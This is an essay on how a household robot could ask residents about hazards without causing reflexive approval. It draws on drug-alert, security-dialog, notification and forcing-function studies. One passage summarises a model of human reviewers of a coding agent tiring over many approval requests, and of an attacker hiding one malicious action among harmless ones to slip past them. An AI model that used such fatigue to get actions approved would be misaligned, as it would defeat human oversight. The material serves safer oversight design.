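Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital that sorted them into levels and 10% at the hospital that didn't. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the 100% isn't evidence of doctors' judgment because the software gave them no choice. The moderately severe alerts are more informative. Doctors complied with 29% of those with levels and 10% without, the same as the overall rates. The hospitals weren't randomly assigned, so they may have differed in other ways, and the comparison can't show which feature of the levels made the difference.

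Labels don't always have this effect. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts the result with a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts.

Tang and colleagues report a much steeper gradient. In 2024, software at a Shanghai hospital flagged 123,914 of about 2.56 million prescriptions as inappropriate and sorted them into three levels according to what the doctor had to do next.

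| Level | What the doctor had to do | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

As with the hospital in the American study, the top figure mostly reflects what the software allowed. The other two rows suggest that a notice has little effect if the doctor can carry on without responding, but the levels also covered different problems, and doctors were far more willing to change some things than others. Across all levels, the hospital stopped 68% of prescriptions with a doubtful dose or frequency and under 2% of those where the drug didn't seem to suit the diagnosis. Alerts about the dose of one nasal spray, mometasone, accounted for 37% of all prescriptions stopped. A wrong dose is easy to check and correct,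 which may matter as much as the alert's level.

The reminders resemble an announcement from a robot that says, "I'm putting this beside the bleach, so tell me if that's a problem," and carries on. If residents respond as the doctors did, almost none will object. A robot that suspects a hazard should therefore wait for an answer before continuing.

### Whether acceptance is the right measure

High compliance with alerts is a sign of success only if most alerts deserve it. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified a change before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, doctors were already dealing with the interaction or it didn't matter for that patient. A hospital whose doctors accepted every alert would change many prescriptions for no benefit.

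Overriding an alert doesn't always mean ignoring it, either. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). So in about 60% of cases, the software recorded an override even though the doctor said they would follow the advice.

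Some of those doctors may have picked the quickest reason on the list. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, point out that a doctor who promises to lower a dose or order a test still has to do it after the alert has gone, unless the alert lets them do it on the spot. A robot can avoid this delay by offering the safer action as an answer. If it asks "Shall I keep it on the worktop until you've checked?", the resident can choose the precaution at once, whereas answering "Yes, I'll check it later" leaves the bottle beside the bleach in the meantime.

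The Paterno and Tang figures count all changed prescriptions, whether or not they needed changing, so they give neither a catch rate nor a false refusal rate. Urgency levels clearly can change what doctors do, but these studies don't show that the levels help doctors tell dangerous combinations from harmless ones.

### Too many urgent queries

Urgency levels lose their value when too many queries get the highest rating. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where this seems to have happened. The hospital's software produced 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021, and doctors overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of blood-thinning drugs caused almost half of the alerts. The software checked for overlapping drugs over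 too long a period and didn't account for patient data such as heart tracings.

An alert's severity label is sometimes wrong. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists checked 647 alerts, nearly all of them high-severity, and judged the content of 17.3% inappropriate. In 25 cases, the software labelled a drug combination severe although it carried only a possible or conditional risk of disturbing the heart's rhythm.

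Manufacturers have a reason to overstate urgency, because they may be held responsible for an injury if they rank a real hazard too low, but will only annoy customers if they rank a harmless bottle too high. They also have to write their rules before they know the details of any particular case. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* notes that drug database vendors rate interactions for generic situations because they lack the patient's details. It also found no clear agreement on how many severity levels to use.

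A household robot has one advantage in that it can look in the cupboard under the sink. If it finds no bleach there, or anything else that could react with the bottle's contents, it can rank the query lower. It loses this advantage if a rule makes it treat every unlabelled bottle as an emergency.

To find overrated queries, a manufacturer would need an independent check on residents' answers, such as a trial in which researchers find out what was actually in the bottles. The teaching hospital had pharmacists to judge the overrides independently. Residents might always approve a query because it is overrated or because they have stopped paying attention, so software that relied on approvals alone might demote the queries that need fixing.

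### Hazards in the quiet level

The opposite error is harder to notice. If the robot mistakes descaler for plant water, it may treat where to keep the bottle as a matter of taste, store it beside the bleach and wait until evening to ask.

The Shanghai hospital shows how large such a gap can be. Until April 2024, its software flagged between two and four wrong doses of mometasone a month. Pharmacists then revised the dosage rules for children aged 3 to 11, and in May the software flagged 3,022. Doctors had presumably been writing similar prescriptions before then without any alert. Studying how doctors responded to alerts could not have revealed the problem, because there were almost no alerts.

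Sorting therefore helps only if the gain on the prominent queries outweighs the loss on the hidden ones. Let m be the share of hazards that the robot wrongly puts in the batch. The overall catch rate is then

(1 − m) × (catch rate for prominent queries) + m × (catch rate for batched queries)

Suppose residents catch half of all hazards when the robot doesn't sort its queries. If the robot sorts them and mistakenly puts a tenth of the hazards in the low-stakes batch, where residents catch none, residents would have to catch more than 56% of the hazards in the prominent queries for sorting to help. That seems achievable if sorting removes most of the clutter. But if the robot misplaces 40% of the hazards, residents would have to catch more than 83% of the rest.

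The robot can reduce the danger of mistakenly batching a hazard by taking only easily reversible actions while a question waits in the batch. It can also ask separately about anything it can't identify. The spray bottle would then always get its own query, even if it seems to hold plant water, but a household with many unlabelled bottles would get many queries.

Removing queries because the resident is knowledgeable is also risky. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* cites a warning against switching off alerts for experienced doctors, who still make mistakes when they are distracted or forget something. Similarly, a chemistry teacher who knows that mixing descaler and bleach is dangerous may still forget which bottle contains the descaler.

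### Choosing the moment

If a query can wait ten minutes, the robot can pick a better moment to ask it. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) tested how much timing matters for computer security messages.

Twenty-four people learned which browser extension permissions were malicious. Then, in a brain scanner, they memorised seven-digit codes and responded to warnings that listed the permissions an extension wanted. They had to reject any warning that included a malicious permission. They responded wrongly to 22.9% of warnings that appeared while they were holding a code in mind and 8.8% of those that appeared just after they had recalled it, close to the 7.4% for people with no code to remember. Activity in a brain region involved in retrieving memories was also lower when a warning interrupted the memory task, and people with larger drops tended to have larger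 increases in mistakes.

Interruption roughly tripled the participants' mistakes, even though they had passed a quiz on the permissions and knew the right answers. The error rate seems to combine approving malicious permissions with rejecting acceptable ones, so it doesn't show whether interruption makes people more inclined to approve requests.

In an exploratory study by Williams, people were more likely to accept fraudulent computer update messages when the messages interrupted a demanding memory task than when they came after it, although the effect depended on the message's content.

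Jenkins and colleagues then ran a more realistic experiment online with 856 people, who believed their job was to watch and summarise a video. At one of nine moments, a message from the Chrome browser offered to remove unwanted software. When it appeared while people were in the middle of something, 74% to 87% ignored it, and they ignored it most often while copying a code from one page to another. At the five quieter moments, 22% to 46% ignored it, and they ignored it least often while waiting for a page to load or a file to process.

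In this experiment, the researchers counted any response as paying attention, even clicking "Dismiss", because some people in a pilot had dismissed the message after concluding that it was itself malicious. People who responded at the quieter moments also moved the mouse more slowly and less directly. The researchers take this as a sign of thought, but neither measure shows that these people made a better choice.

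For a robot, the equivalent moments might be while the kettle boils or just after the resident puts down the phone. To find them, the robot has to watch what the resident is doing, which some households won't want. A home with small children may have no quiet moments until the evening. The robot then has to leave the bottle alone for longer, which is another reason to make waiting safe. The robot should mention the smoking pan even during a phone call.

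### Saving questions for later

In the main experiment on batching, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019, *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*) randomly assigned people to two weeks of receiving phone notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day or never. They analysed data from 237 participants, all living in India.

People who got their notifications in batches at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm felt less stressed, more productive and in a better mood than people who received them as usual. They scored 2.08 on a five-point scale of inattention, compared with 2.52, and unlocked their phones about a third less often, but they worried more about missing important notifications. Hourly batches made hardly any difference, except that people felt less interrupted. People who received no notifications felt more anxious.

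The study tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and it excluded 108 people who completed too few daily surveys, so some of the smaller differences may not hold up. More importantly, nearly all the outcomes are people's own reports of how they felt, and the researchers didn't measure whether people made better decisions about what the notifications contained. An article on the study, *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, also reports that the researchers collected no objective measures of learning or memory.

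The result is still a reason to batch questions about mugs, because a resident who feels less harassed is less likely to switch off the robot's questions. It also suggests that a few batches a day work better than one every hour. But under the study's timetable, a question that arises just after 9 pm waits twelve hours, so the robot should batch only questions that can safely wait until morning.

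Some people may prefer to be asked straight away, as most participants in the smart-glasses study did when teaching a robot where things go. A robot could ask about the mugs while the resident is unloading the dishwasher and save the question for later only if the resident is busy with something else.

### Attention as a limited budget

Deciding how many questions to ask is harder if each one makes the next less effective. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for software that decides which of a coding agent's actions need a person's approval. The model assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action at first and becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests:

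r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of requests so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one then falls to 50% by the 50th request and stays at 20% from the 65th.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that an AI model had scored for risk, many of them deliberately hard to judge. If a reviewer never tired, the best policy would be to ask about almost everything, because Turan counts a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a needless question. But when the reviewer does tire, asking about everything lets more danger through than asking about roughly two-thirds of the actions.

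| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the software asks about everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation included no human reviewers. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and the size of the effect depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Real reviewers also start out far from perfect, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

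The model also doesn't account for rest. If attention recovered fully overnight, a household robot that asks five questions a day wouldn't reach even the lowest capacity in the table. But the brain-scan experiment on habituation suggests that recovery weakens over several days. A needless question can do harm beyond the few seconds it takes, because it may lower the chance of catching the next hazard. The 64% figure isn't a recommendation for how much a robot should ask about.

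Turan also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. Software that asks about 88% of routine actions lets the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If it asks about 26% of them, the reviewer stays alert until about 100 harmless actions have passed. The same could happen at home without an attacker. A robot new to a kitchen may ask fifty questions about where things go, and the one about the spray bottle could come forty-fifth.

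One answer is to limit how many questions a robot can ask. The robot in *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps the same person over several days and has a daily limit on questions. Before acting, it estimates what the person is trying to do and what help they need, and decides at each stage whether to ask. The main version learns from rewards, which are highest when it rightly acts without asking, slightly lower when it asks a necessary question, and lowest when it fails to ask one.

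He and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated people in five simulated homes. Robots that could ask questions generally gave better help than robots that couldn't, but the ones that asked most weren't necessarily the best. The versions trained to weigh the burden of asking a question did well with fewer questions. They often asked a lot at first, then relied more on what they had learned.

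The simulated people always answered correctly, so the tests can't show whether a budget prevents reflexive approval. The tasks also didn't involve hazards, which make it riskier for the robot to act on its best guess once the budget runs out. A robot that had used up the day's questions on mugs, for example, would store the spray bottle without asking. For safety queries, the budget should limit only the batch of low-stakes queries, and a robot that has run out of questions should leave objects it is unsure about where they are.

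The measure He and colleagues use to score the trade-off, accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions per step, would also mislead a designer who cared about safety. A robot that is right 80% of the time and asks one question every two steps scores 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or 0.53. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores higher, at 0.60, despite making twice as many mistakes. The measure treats every question as equally burdensome, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and every mistake as equally bad.

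### "Approve all"

Batching is meant to prevent reflexive approval, but it can also encourage it. Suppose the robot shows ten saved questions on a tablet each evening, with a button marked "Approve all". If 3% of the proposals are hazardous, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the ten is, and a single tap approves it with the rest. If sorting has reduced the share to 0.3%, the chance is about 3% each evening, which still adds up over many evenings.

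Designers could lay out the batch in several ways.

| Design | What an unthinking reply does | Effort for ten questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One "Approve all" button | Approves everything | One tap |
| A list followed by "Anything to change?" | Approves everything | One word, after listening to the list |
| A yes/no button for each item | Approves everything, one item at a time | Ten taps |
| A choice for each item, with nothing selected in advance | Picks places arbitrarily or leaves items undecided | Ten choices |
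| "Approve all" within one kind of object, with unusual items listed separately | Approves the mugs and leaves the unusual items undecided | One tap plus a choice for each unusual item |

No known published experiment has compared these designs in a home. Separate yes/no buttons add effort without guaranteeing attention. Anthropic's testers responded to commands one at a time and still approved most of the dangerous ones. Asking residents to choose a place for every mug should make them think more, but few would keep it up for long.

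Grouping by kind looks like the best compromise. The resident can approve "all the mugs on the lower shelf" in one tap, which is sensible because the items are alike. Anything that doesn't fit a group appears below with its own choices, and the robot leaves it alone until the resident picks one. This depends on the robot noticing what is unusual, so a bottle it confidently mistakes for a vase could still end up in the wrong group.

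A batch is safer still if approving every question in it would do no harm. If a resident then taps the button without reading, some crockery may end up in the wrong place. The layout then serves as a second safeguard, against hazards that the robot has wrongly put in the batch.

The batch should also look and sound different from the more serious queries, so that the habit of tapping "Approve all" doesn't carry over to them. For example, the robot could show the batch on the tablet and ask about suspected hazards aloud.

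### Permissions that last

A resident who is tired of answering may say, "Just put bottles under the sink from now on." This is a *standing permission*, which lets the robot act without asking in future. It can save both sides a lot of trouble, because the resident considers the matter only once, perhaps carefully. But if the resident answers carelessly, the robot will apply that answer to every later case.

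Coding agents show how broad such permissions become. Users of Claude Code can write *allow-rules*, which let the agent run certain commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written at least one by June 2026. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything that runs through a programming tool such as Python, which is almost as broad in practice. It isn't clear whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so either about a quarter or about half of users had rules this broad. 62% had either told the agent not to ask again about a command or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

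Some of these users may have good reasons, such as working on a machine where nothing valuable can break. But a rule for Python is easy to misjudge, because it specifies the tool and not what the tool will do. "Put bottles under the sink" has the same flaw, because the danger depends on what the bottles contain.

A safer permission includes the condition that makes the action safe. "Sealed bottles of washing-up liquid can go under the sink" covers most of the tedious cases and excludes the spray bottle. Residents won't be that specific while cooking, so the robot has to propose the narrower version: "I'll do that for bottles with labels I can read. I'll still ask about the others." The resident might also agree to this without thinking, but that would be much less dangerous than agreeing to the original rule.

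Security engineers call the general idea *least privilege*, meaning that a program should have only the access it needs for its task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists it first among its ten principles for managing AI agents.

A robot can also decline to apply a permission that is too broad. While Claude Code is in automatic mode, where another AI model checks the agent's actions, it suspends rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code but keeps narrower ones. A household robot could likewise accept "put bottles under the sink" and still ask about anything that might react with bleach. It should tell the resident about the exception when they give the permission. Otherwise the next query will look as though the robot has forgotten what they said, and they may respond by giving it an even broader permission.

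Permissions also go out of date, since the spray bottle may hold water in March and descaler in June. Patient Safety Solutions reports that doctors were especially likely to override a drug alert if the patient had taken the drug before. That is often reasonable because a drug is the same substance each time, but the contents of a refillable bottle can change. The robot could let a permission lapse when it sees someone refill the bottle, when a new chemical appears in the cupboard, or after a few months. Because each lapse means another question, permissions should be short for refillable bottles but can last indefinitely for mugs.

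## Cognitive forcing functions and what they cost

A resident can approve a well-worded, well-timed query without thinking, just as they can a bad one. A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. It might make them wait, give their own answer first, or repeat the part of the query that matters. In experiments, people often catch more of a machine's mistakes with these designs, but some of the designs also make people reject more good suggestions.

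### From the clinic to the kitchen

Cognitive forcing functions come from medicine, where many wrong diagnoses result from biased reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge. Buçinca and colleagues describe two kinds of remedy. Educational strategies teach doctors about common reasoning errors, in the hope that they will remember the lesson later. Forcing functions intervene while the doctor is deciding, for example by requiring the doctor to work through a checklist, take a *diagnostic time-out* (a pause to reconsider before acting) or explicitly rule out another diagnosis. According to the studies Buçinca and colleagues cite, forcing functions improve diagnosis more than education does.

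The usual explanation is that people think in two ways. *System 1* is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb, while *System 2* is slow and deliberate and takes effort. System 1 handles most daily decisions, generally well, and experts depend on it too. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people form a general view of how good an AI is and apply it to all its suggestions, rarely examining each one. A resident who thinks the robot is usually right about bottles will approve the descaler along with the plant water. A forcing function is meant to interrupt that rule of thumb long enough for the resident to consider the particular bottle.

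This only helps if thinking would produce the right answer, which it won't for someone who has never seen the bottle before.

A simpler explanation for why a delay might work is that it reduces the time a resident saves by not checking. Suppose checking the bottle takes 20 seconds. Skipping the check saves all 20 if the robot accepts an instant yes, but only ten if the robot won't accept a yes for the first ten seconds. If this explanation is right, a delay should help when the resident can use the time to check, and do little when there is nothing to look at.

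### Five designs for the spray bottle

Researchers have tested several kinds of forcing function on screens. The table gives a spoken version of each and the easiest way for a resident to get past it without thinking.

| Design | What the robot says | How to get past it without thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | "This would go next to the bleach. Have a look at it, and I'll ask for your answer in ten seconds." | Wait, then say yes |
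| Answering first | "What do you think is in this bottle? Then I'll tell you my guess." | Say "water" out of habit |
| Advice on request | "Where should this bottle go? I have a suggestion if you want one." | Ask for the suggestion and accept it |
| Naming an assumption | "I'm planning to put this next to the bleach. What am I assuming about what's in it?" | Say "that it's fine" |
| Blocking approval | "This would go next to the bleach. If you want me to go ahead, tell me what it'll be next to." | Repeat "the bleach" without considering what that means |

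Answering first resembles a content question because the robot asks about the contents in both cases, but in answering first the robot already has a guess and withholds it. If the resident heard the guess first, *anchoring* could pull their answer towards it.

Any forcing function should slow down only approvals. A resident who says "no" or "stop" should get an immediate response. The robot shouldn't use a forcing function when cooking oil is smoking, because ten seconds of reflection could increase the danger of fire.

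### The meal experiment

The best-known test of forcing functions with AI advice is the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online. For each picture of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrates correctly 75% of the time. The rest of the time, it suggested replacing a different ingredient.

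Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, some with a confidence figure when the AI's confidence was low. The rest used one of three forcing functions: they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, made their own choice before seeing it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Each participant answered twelve scored questions with each of two designs.

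| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Picked the right ingredient and the best replacement, all questions | 35% | 33% | 17% |

Forcing functions more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But people who never saw the AI's suggestion did far better still, so the forcing functions recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

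Performance over all the questions barely improved, rising by one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so a 19-point gain on those questions should have raised the total by almost five points. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people using forcing functions found the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion at once. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, and the five-point loss could be due to chance.

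If the loss is real, it matters more in a home, where wrong proposals are rarer. If 3% of proposals were hazardous, then per 100 queries the same changes would produce 0.6 more correct answers on hazardous proposals and about 4.9 fewer on safe ones. The forcing function would be worth using only if missing a hazard were at least eight or nine times as bad as getting a safe proposal wrong.

The three forcing functions didn't differ reliably from one another, and the researchers report their results together, so the experiment doesn't show whether a 30-second wait works as well as having people answer first. The researchers also excluded 49 of the 260 recruits for choosing, on more than 55% of questions, to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. That is a sensible way to clean the data, but it leaves out some of the people a robot designer would most like to reach, since a household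 robot also has to query inattentive people.

### Naming what a plan takes for granted

A robot's plan often has several steps, and the dangerous part may be an assumption behind them, such as that a clear liquid is water. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of making people examine an AI's plan. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council minutes. For each task, the AI presented a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

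Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was for use. One group then had to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it, either by selecting from a list or writing their own answer. Another group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". All participants then rated the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the planted error.

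People who named assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered what-if questions accepted it most often. These two groups differed by a statistically significant amount, but neither differed reliably from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Yet the paper's abstract states that naming assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". Readers could easily take this to mean that it worked better than no intervention, which the direct comparison doesn't show.

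The appendix makes the result harder to interpret. It reports a statistical model of how often people judged the AI's work correctly, adjusted for the task and for participants' thinking styles and experience with AI. The odds of a correct judgment were 0.45 times as high for people who named assumptions as for people with no intervention. The adjusted accuracy rates were 58% for what-if questions, 52% for no intervention, 42% for both exercises and 33% for naming assumptions. Taken literally, these figures mean that naming assumptions made people worse at judging the AI's work.

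In the raw data, however, people who named assumptions had the highest accuracy of the four groups. People were also less accurate on the tasks with planted errors in the raw data but more accurate on them in the model. The most likely explanation is that the data fed into the model coded wrong judgments as 1 and right ones as 0, the opposite of what the appendix states. The adjusted accuracy would then be 67% for naming assumptions and 48% for no intervention, which would support the abstract. One passage in the appendix fits this explanation, because it treats the low figure for naming assumptions as a sign of fewer mistakes.

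Even if the coding was reversed, it would still be unclear whether the two groups differ. The odds ratio of 0.45 is statistically significant, but the difference between the same groups is not significant in the appendix's test, which corrects for multiple comparisons. Until Ghosh and colleagues clarify the coding, it is safest to rely on the raw comparison, in which naming assumptions worked better than what-if questions. Whether it worked better than doing nothing is unclear.

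The exercise may also have given people a hint, because an AI model had written the options for each step, and these showed people what the plan might be assuming. A robot that asks "What am I assuming?" gives the resident no such hint, so its question is harder to answer. It could instead ask, "Am I assuming that the bottle is empty, or that what's in it is safe near bleach?" Even a resident who picks an answer at random would then have heard about the risk.

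### Blocking approval until people handle the key fact

The most direct approach is to block approval until the person has dealt with the key text. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested this on imitation security dialogs in *Your Attention Please* (2013). When people moved the mouse towards the risky option, the dialog might disable that option for several seconds, reveal the key text gradually, or require them to drag the mouse across the text or retype it. They could always cancel without delay.

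In one experiment, 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing online games saw a dialog asking them to install software. The publisher was listed as Microsoft for some and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. With an ordinary dialog, 61% installed the suspicious software and 63% installed the genuine software, so the misspelling made almost no difference. Requiring people to retype the publisher's name cut suspicious installations to 32% but left genuine ones almost unchanged at 60%.

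Making people repeat a fact draws their attention to it but doesn't explain why it matters. Of the 31 people who installed the suspicious software after retyping, 23 could pick out the strange name "Miicr0s0ft" from a list afterwards, compared with only 9 of 53 with the ordinary dialog. In pilot tests, people who had recognised the name but installed the software anyway often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Similarly, a resident can say "next to the bleach" aloud and still approve because they don't know that some liquids react with bleach.

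A smaller experiment replaced the publisher's name with a permission that an online game requested. The harmless permission was to store a website cookie, and the dangerous one was to access every file on the computer. The table's d′ values measure how well people tell hazardous proposals from safe ones, and are calculated as if each group's refusals came from one person.

| Dialog | Refused access to all files | Refused the cookie | d′ |
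| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 49% | 43% | 0.2 |
| Yellow-on-black text, no delay | 62% | 38% | 0.6 |
| Ten-second delay with an animated highlight | 81% | 76% | 0.2 |
| Retyping the permission | 93% | 77% | 0.7 |

The delay raised the catch rate from 49% to 81%, but refusals of the harmless request rose by just as much. People became more likely to refuse regardless of what the dialog said. Retyping seems to have helped them tell the two requests apart, but it also led about three-quarters of people to refuse a harmless cookie. Some may have decided that a game wasn't worth the typing.

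Most of these groups had only 28 to 37 people, so the d′ figures are rough. Retyping was the only design that reliably beat the ordinary dialog, and only when the researchers excluded people who had knowingly granted the dangerous permission. It is also unclear why retyping discouraged people from accepting a cookie but not from installing genuine software. A household trial should therefore measure false refusals for the exact task and wording the robot will use.

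### Forcing after repetition

Yellow text worked surprisingly well on people seeing it for the first time, but much worse once they were used to it. In a further experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, 872 people spent up to five minutes answering the same dialog as many times as they could. At first, the key text showed only a running count of the dialogs they had answered, and the only possible answer was "Yes". Halfway through the five minutes, or in some groups after 22 dialogs, the text changed to an instruction to press "No" if they wanted to finish early.

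When the dialog was ordinary or used yellow text, 13% to 19% of people acted on the change immediately. With designs that blocked approval, the share ranged from 43% for an animated highlight combined with dragging to 73% for retyping.

The groups that could click through quickly had often seen far more dialogs by then, but people did no better when Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested ordinary and yellow dialogs after only 22 repetitions. Another objection is that blocked dialogs were annoying, which gave people more reason to look for a way out. The task also had nothing to do with safety, so noticing a chance to leave early isn't the same as recognising a hazard.

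The experiment didn't test people who had seen only a few dialogs, so it couldn't show how much repetition had reduced attention. *Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added that comparison the following year. With an ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the changed text fell to a third after more repetition. Some of the blocking designs also became less effective. With the two designs that forced people to interact with the changed text, the share who noticed it did not fall.

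For a robot, this suggests that asking the resident to say what the bottle will stand next to should stay effective longer than a simple pause. The resident can think about something else during a pause, but can't name the neighbouring object without having heard it or looked. However, the evidence concerns reading and moving a mouse. Repeating a spoken phrase may take less attention than retyping a written one, since people can often echo the last few words they heard without taking them in. A robot could make echoing harder by asking about the key fact in different words, such as "What's already on that shelf?"

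### Who answers first

Having the resident answer before the robot gives its view avoids anchoring, but the benefit depends on what the robot does next. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man and gave them advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Changing when people saw the advice didn't improve overall accuracy in any of the three experiments, which had 80, 77 and 86 participants in the final analyses.

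In one experiment, people could choose whether to see the AI's advice. They asked for it on only about 27% of the pairs, and were more likely to follow it when they did. This makes sense if people mostly ask when they are unsure, but that is also when they are least able to spot a mistake. When they hadn't asked, people did better on the pairs the AI got wrong and worse on the pairs it got right.

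In another experiment, people always saw the AI's answer but saw a score for how similar the two faces were only if they asked for it. They asked on about 13% of pairs and were then less likely to follow the AI. Kokje and colleagues think that people asked for the score when they already doubted the answer. Their doubts were often unjustified, and they rejected correct advice more often after asking. So a resident who asks a robot for more detail may want reassurance before agreeing or a reason to refuse.

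The last experiment comes closest to a robot that asks first and speaks up only if it disagrees. People gave their own answer, and the AI's advice appeared only when it differed. They could then change their minds, and did 44% of the time. The results below combine the shares reported for each type of decision.

| | Advice shown at once | Answer first, advice only on disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
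| Final answer right when the AI was wrong | 72% | 62% |
| Final answer wrong when the AI was right | 6% | 4% |

People who answered first stuck to their correct answer 84% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them. But they did worse overall when the AI was wrong, because on about a quarter of those pairs they had made the same mistake as the AI, so nothing prompted them to look again.

The same could happen with the spray bottle. If the resident says "water" and the robot has guessed the same, it will put the bottle beside the bleach if it speaks up only when it disagrees. Two matching guesses are weak evidence when both come from seeing a clear liquid near the watering can. Even when they agree, the robot should ask a question like "Did you fill it yourself?" to learn how the resident knows before it takes a step that could cause serious harm.

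### Time, annoyance and giving up

A forcing function adds time to every query, including the safe ones. If 3% of queries are hazardous, a 30-second wait like the one in the meal experiment adds about 17 minutes of waiting per hazard. If the wait raised the catch rate by 19 percentage points, catching one more hazard would take almost an hour and a half of waiting. If the robot required the wait only for a smaller group of queries, one in five of them hazardous, catching one more hazard would take about 13 minutes of waiting.

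That is a good reason to tie forcing functions to levels of urgency and use them only when the robot can wait and a wrong answer could do lasting harm. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest reserving the strongest forcing functions for the few decisions where software predicts they will help. Either approach fails if the robot mistakes a hazard for a routine matter.

Practice can reduce the time a forcing function takes. In the dialog experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, people took a median of 37 seconds to get through their first dialog that required dragging the mouse across the text, but less than five after repeated use. The dragging itself still added three or four seconds, and the researchers point out that some delay is unavoidable if people have to read the text.

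Annoyance is harder to measure. In the meal experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the others (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not as more difficult to work with. They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and wanted to use them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. The pattern was clearer across individual participants, where those who did best when the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less and want to use it less. A manufacturer that chose its query design by customer satisfaction would probably choose one whose users catch fewer mistakes.

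None of these experiments measured whether people abandon a product because of its forcing functions, since the participants were paid to finish. The study of AI plans provides weak evidence that some might. It assigned people to groups in rotation, so the groups should have started at about the same size, but 60 people finished with no intervention, 50 with what-if questions and only 45 when asked to name assumptions. The extra effort alone can't explain this, because 59 people finished in the group that had to do both exercises. The unequal dropout also makes the results harder to interpret, because those who stayed to name assumptions may have been unusually patient.

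A resident can avoid forcing functions and still use the robot by granting it a broad standing permission. Suppose a forcing function raises the catch rate from 50% to 70%, but some households switch off the queries this way and then catch nothing. The average catch rate would fall back to 50% once 29% of households had done so. A trial that counted only the residents who kept answering would miss this loss.

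### Combining forcing functions

Combining forcing functions may not prevent more errors than using one. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people who both named assumptions and answered what-if questions didn't accept faulty work reliably less often than anyone else. They rated the exercises as more helpful than people who did only one of them did, but they also found them more mentally demanding than people who only named assumptions did.

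Ghosh and colleagues suggest that several prompts may divide people's attention. In separate interviews with twelve people, one said the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process". A resident who has to wait ten seconds, guess the contents, name an assumption and repeat the location would probably concentrate on getting through the procedure and forget about the bottle.

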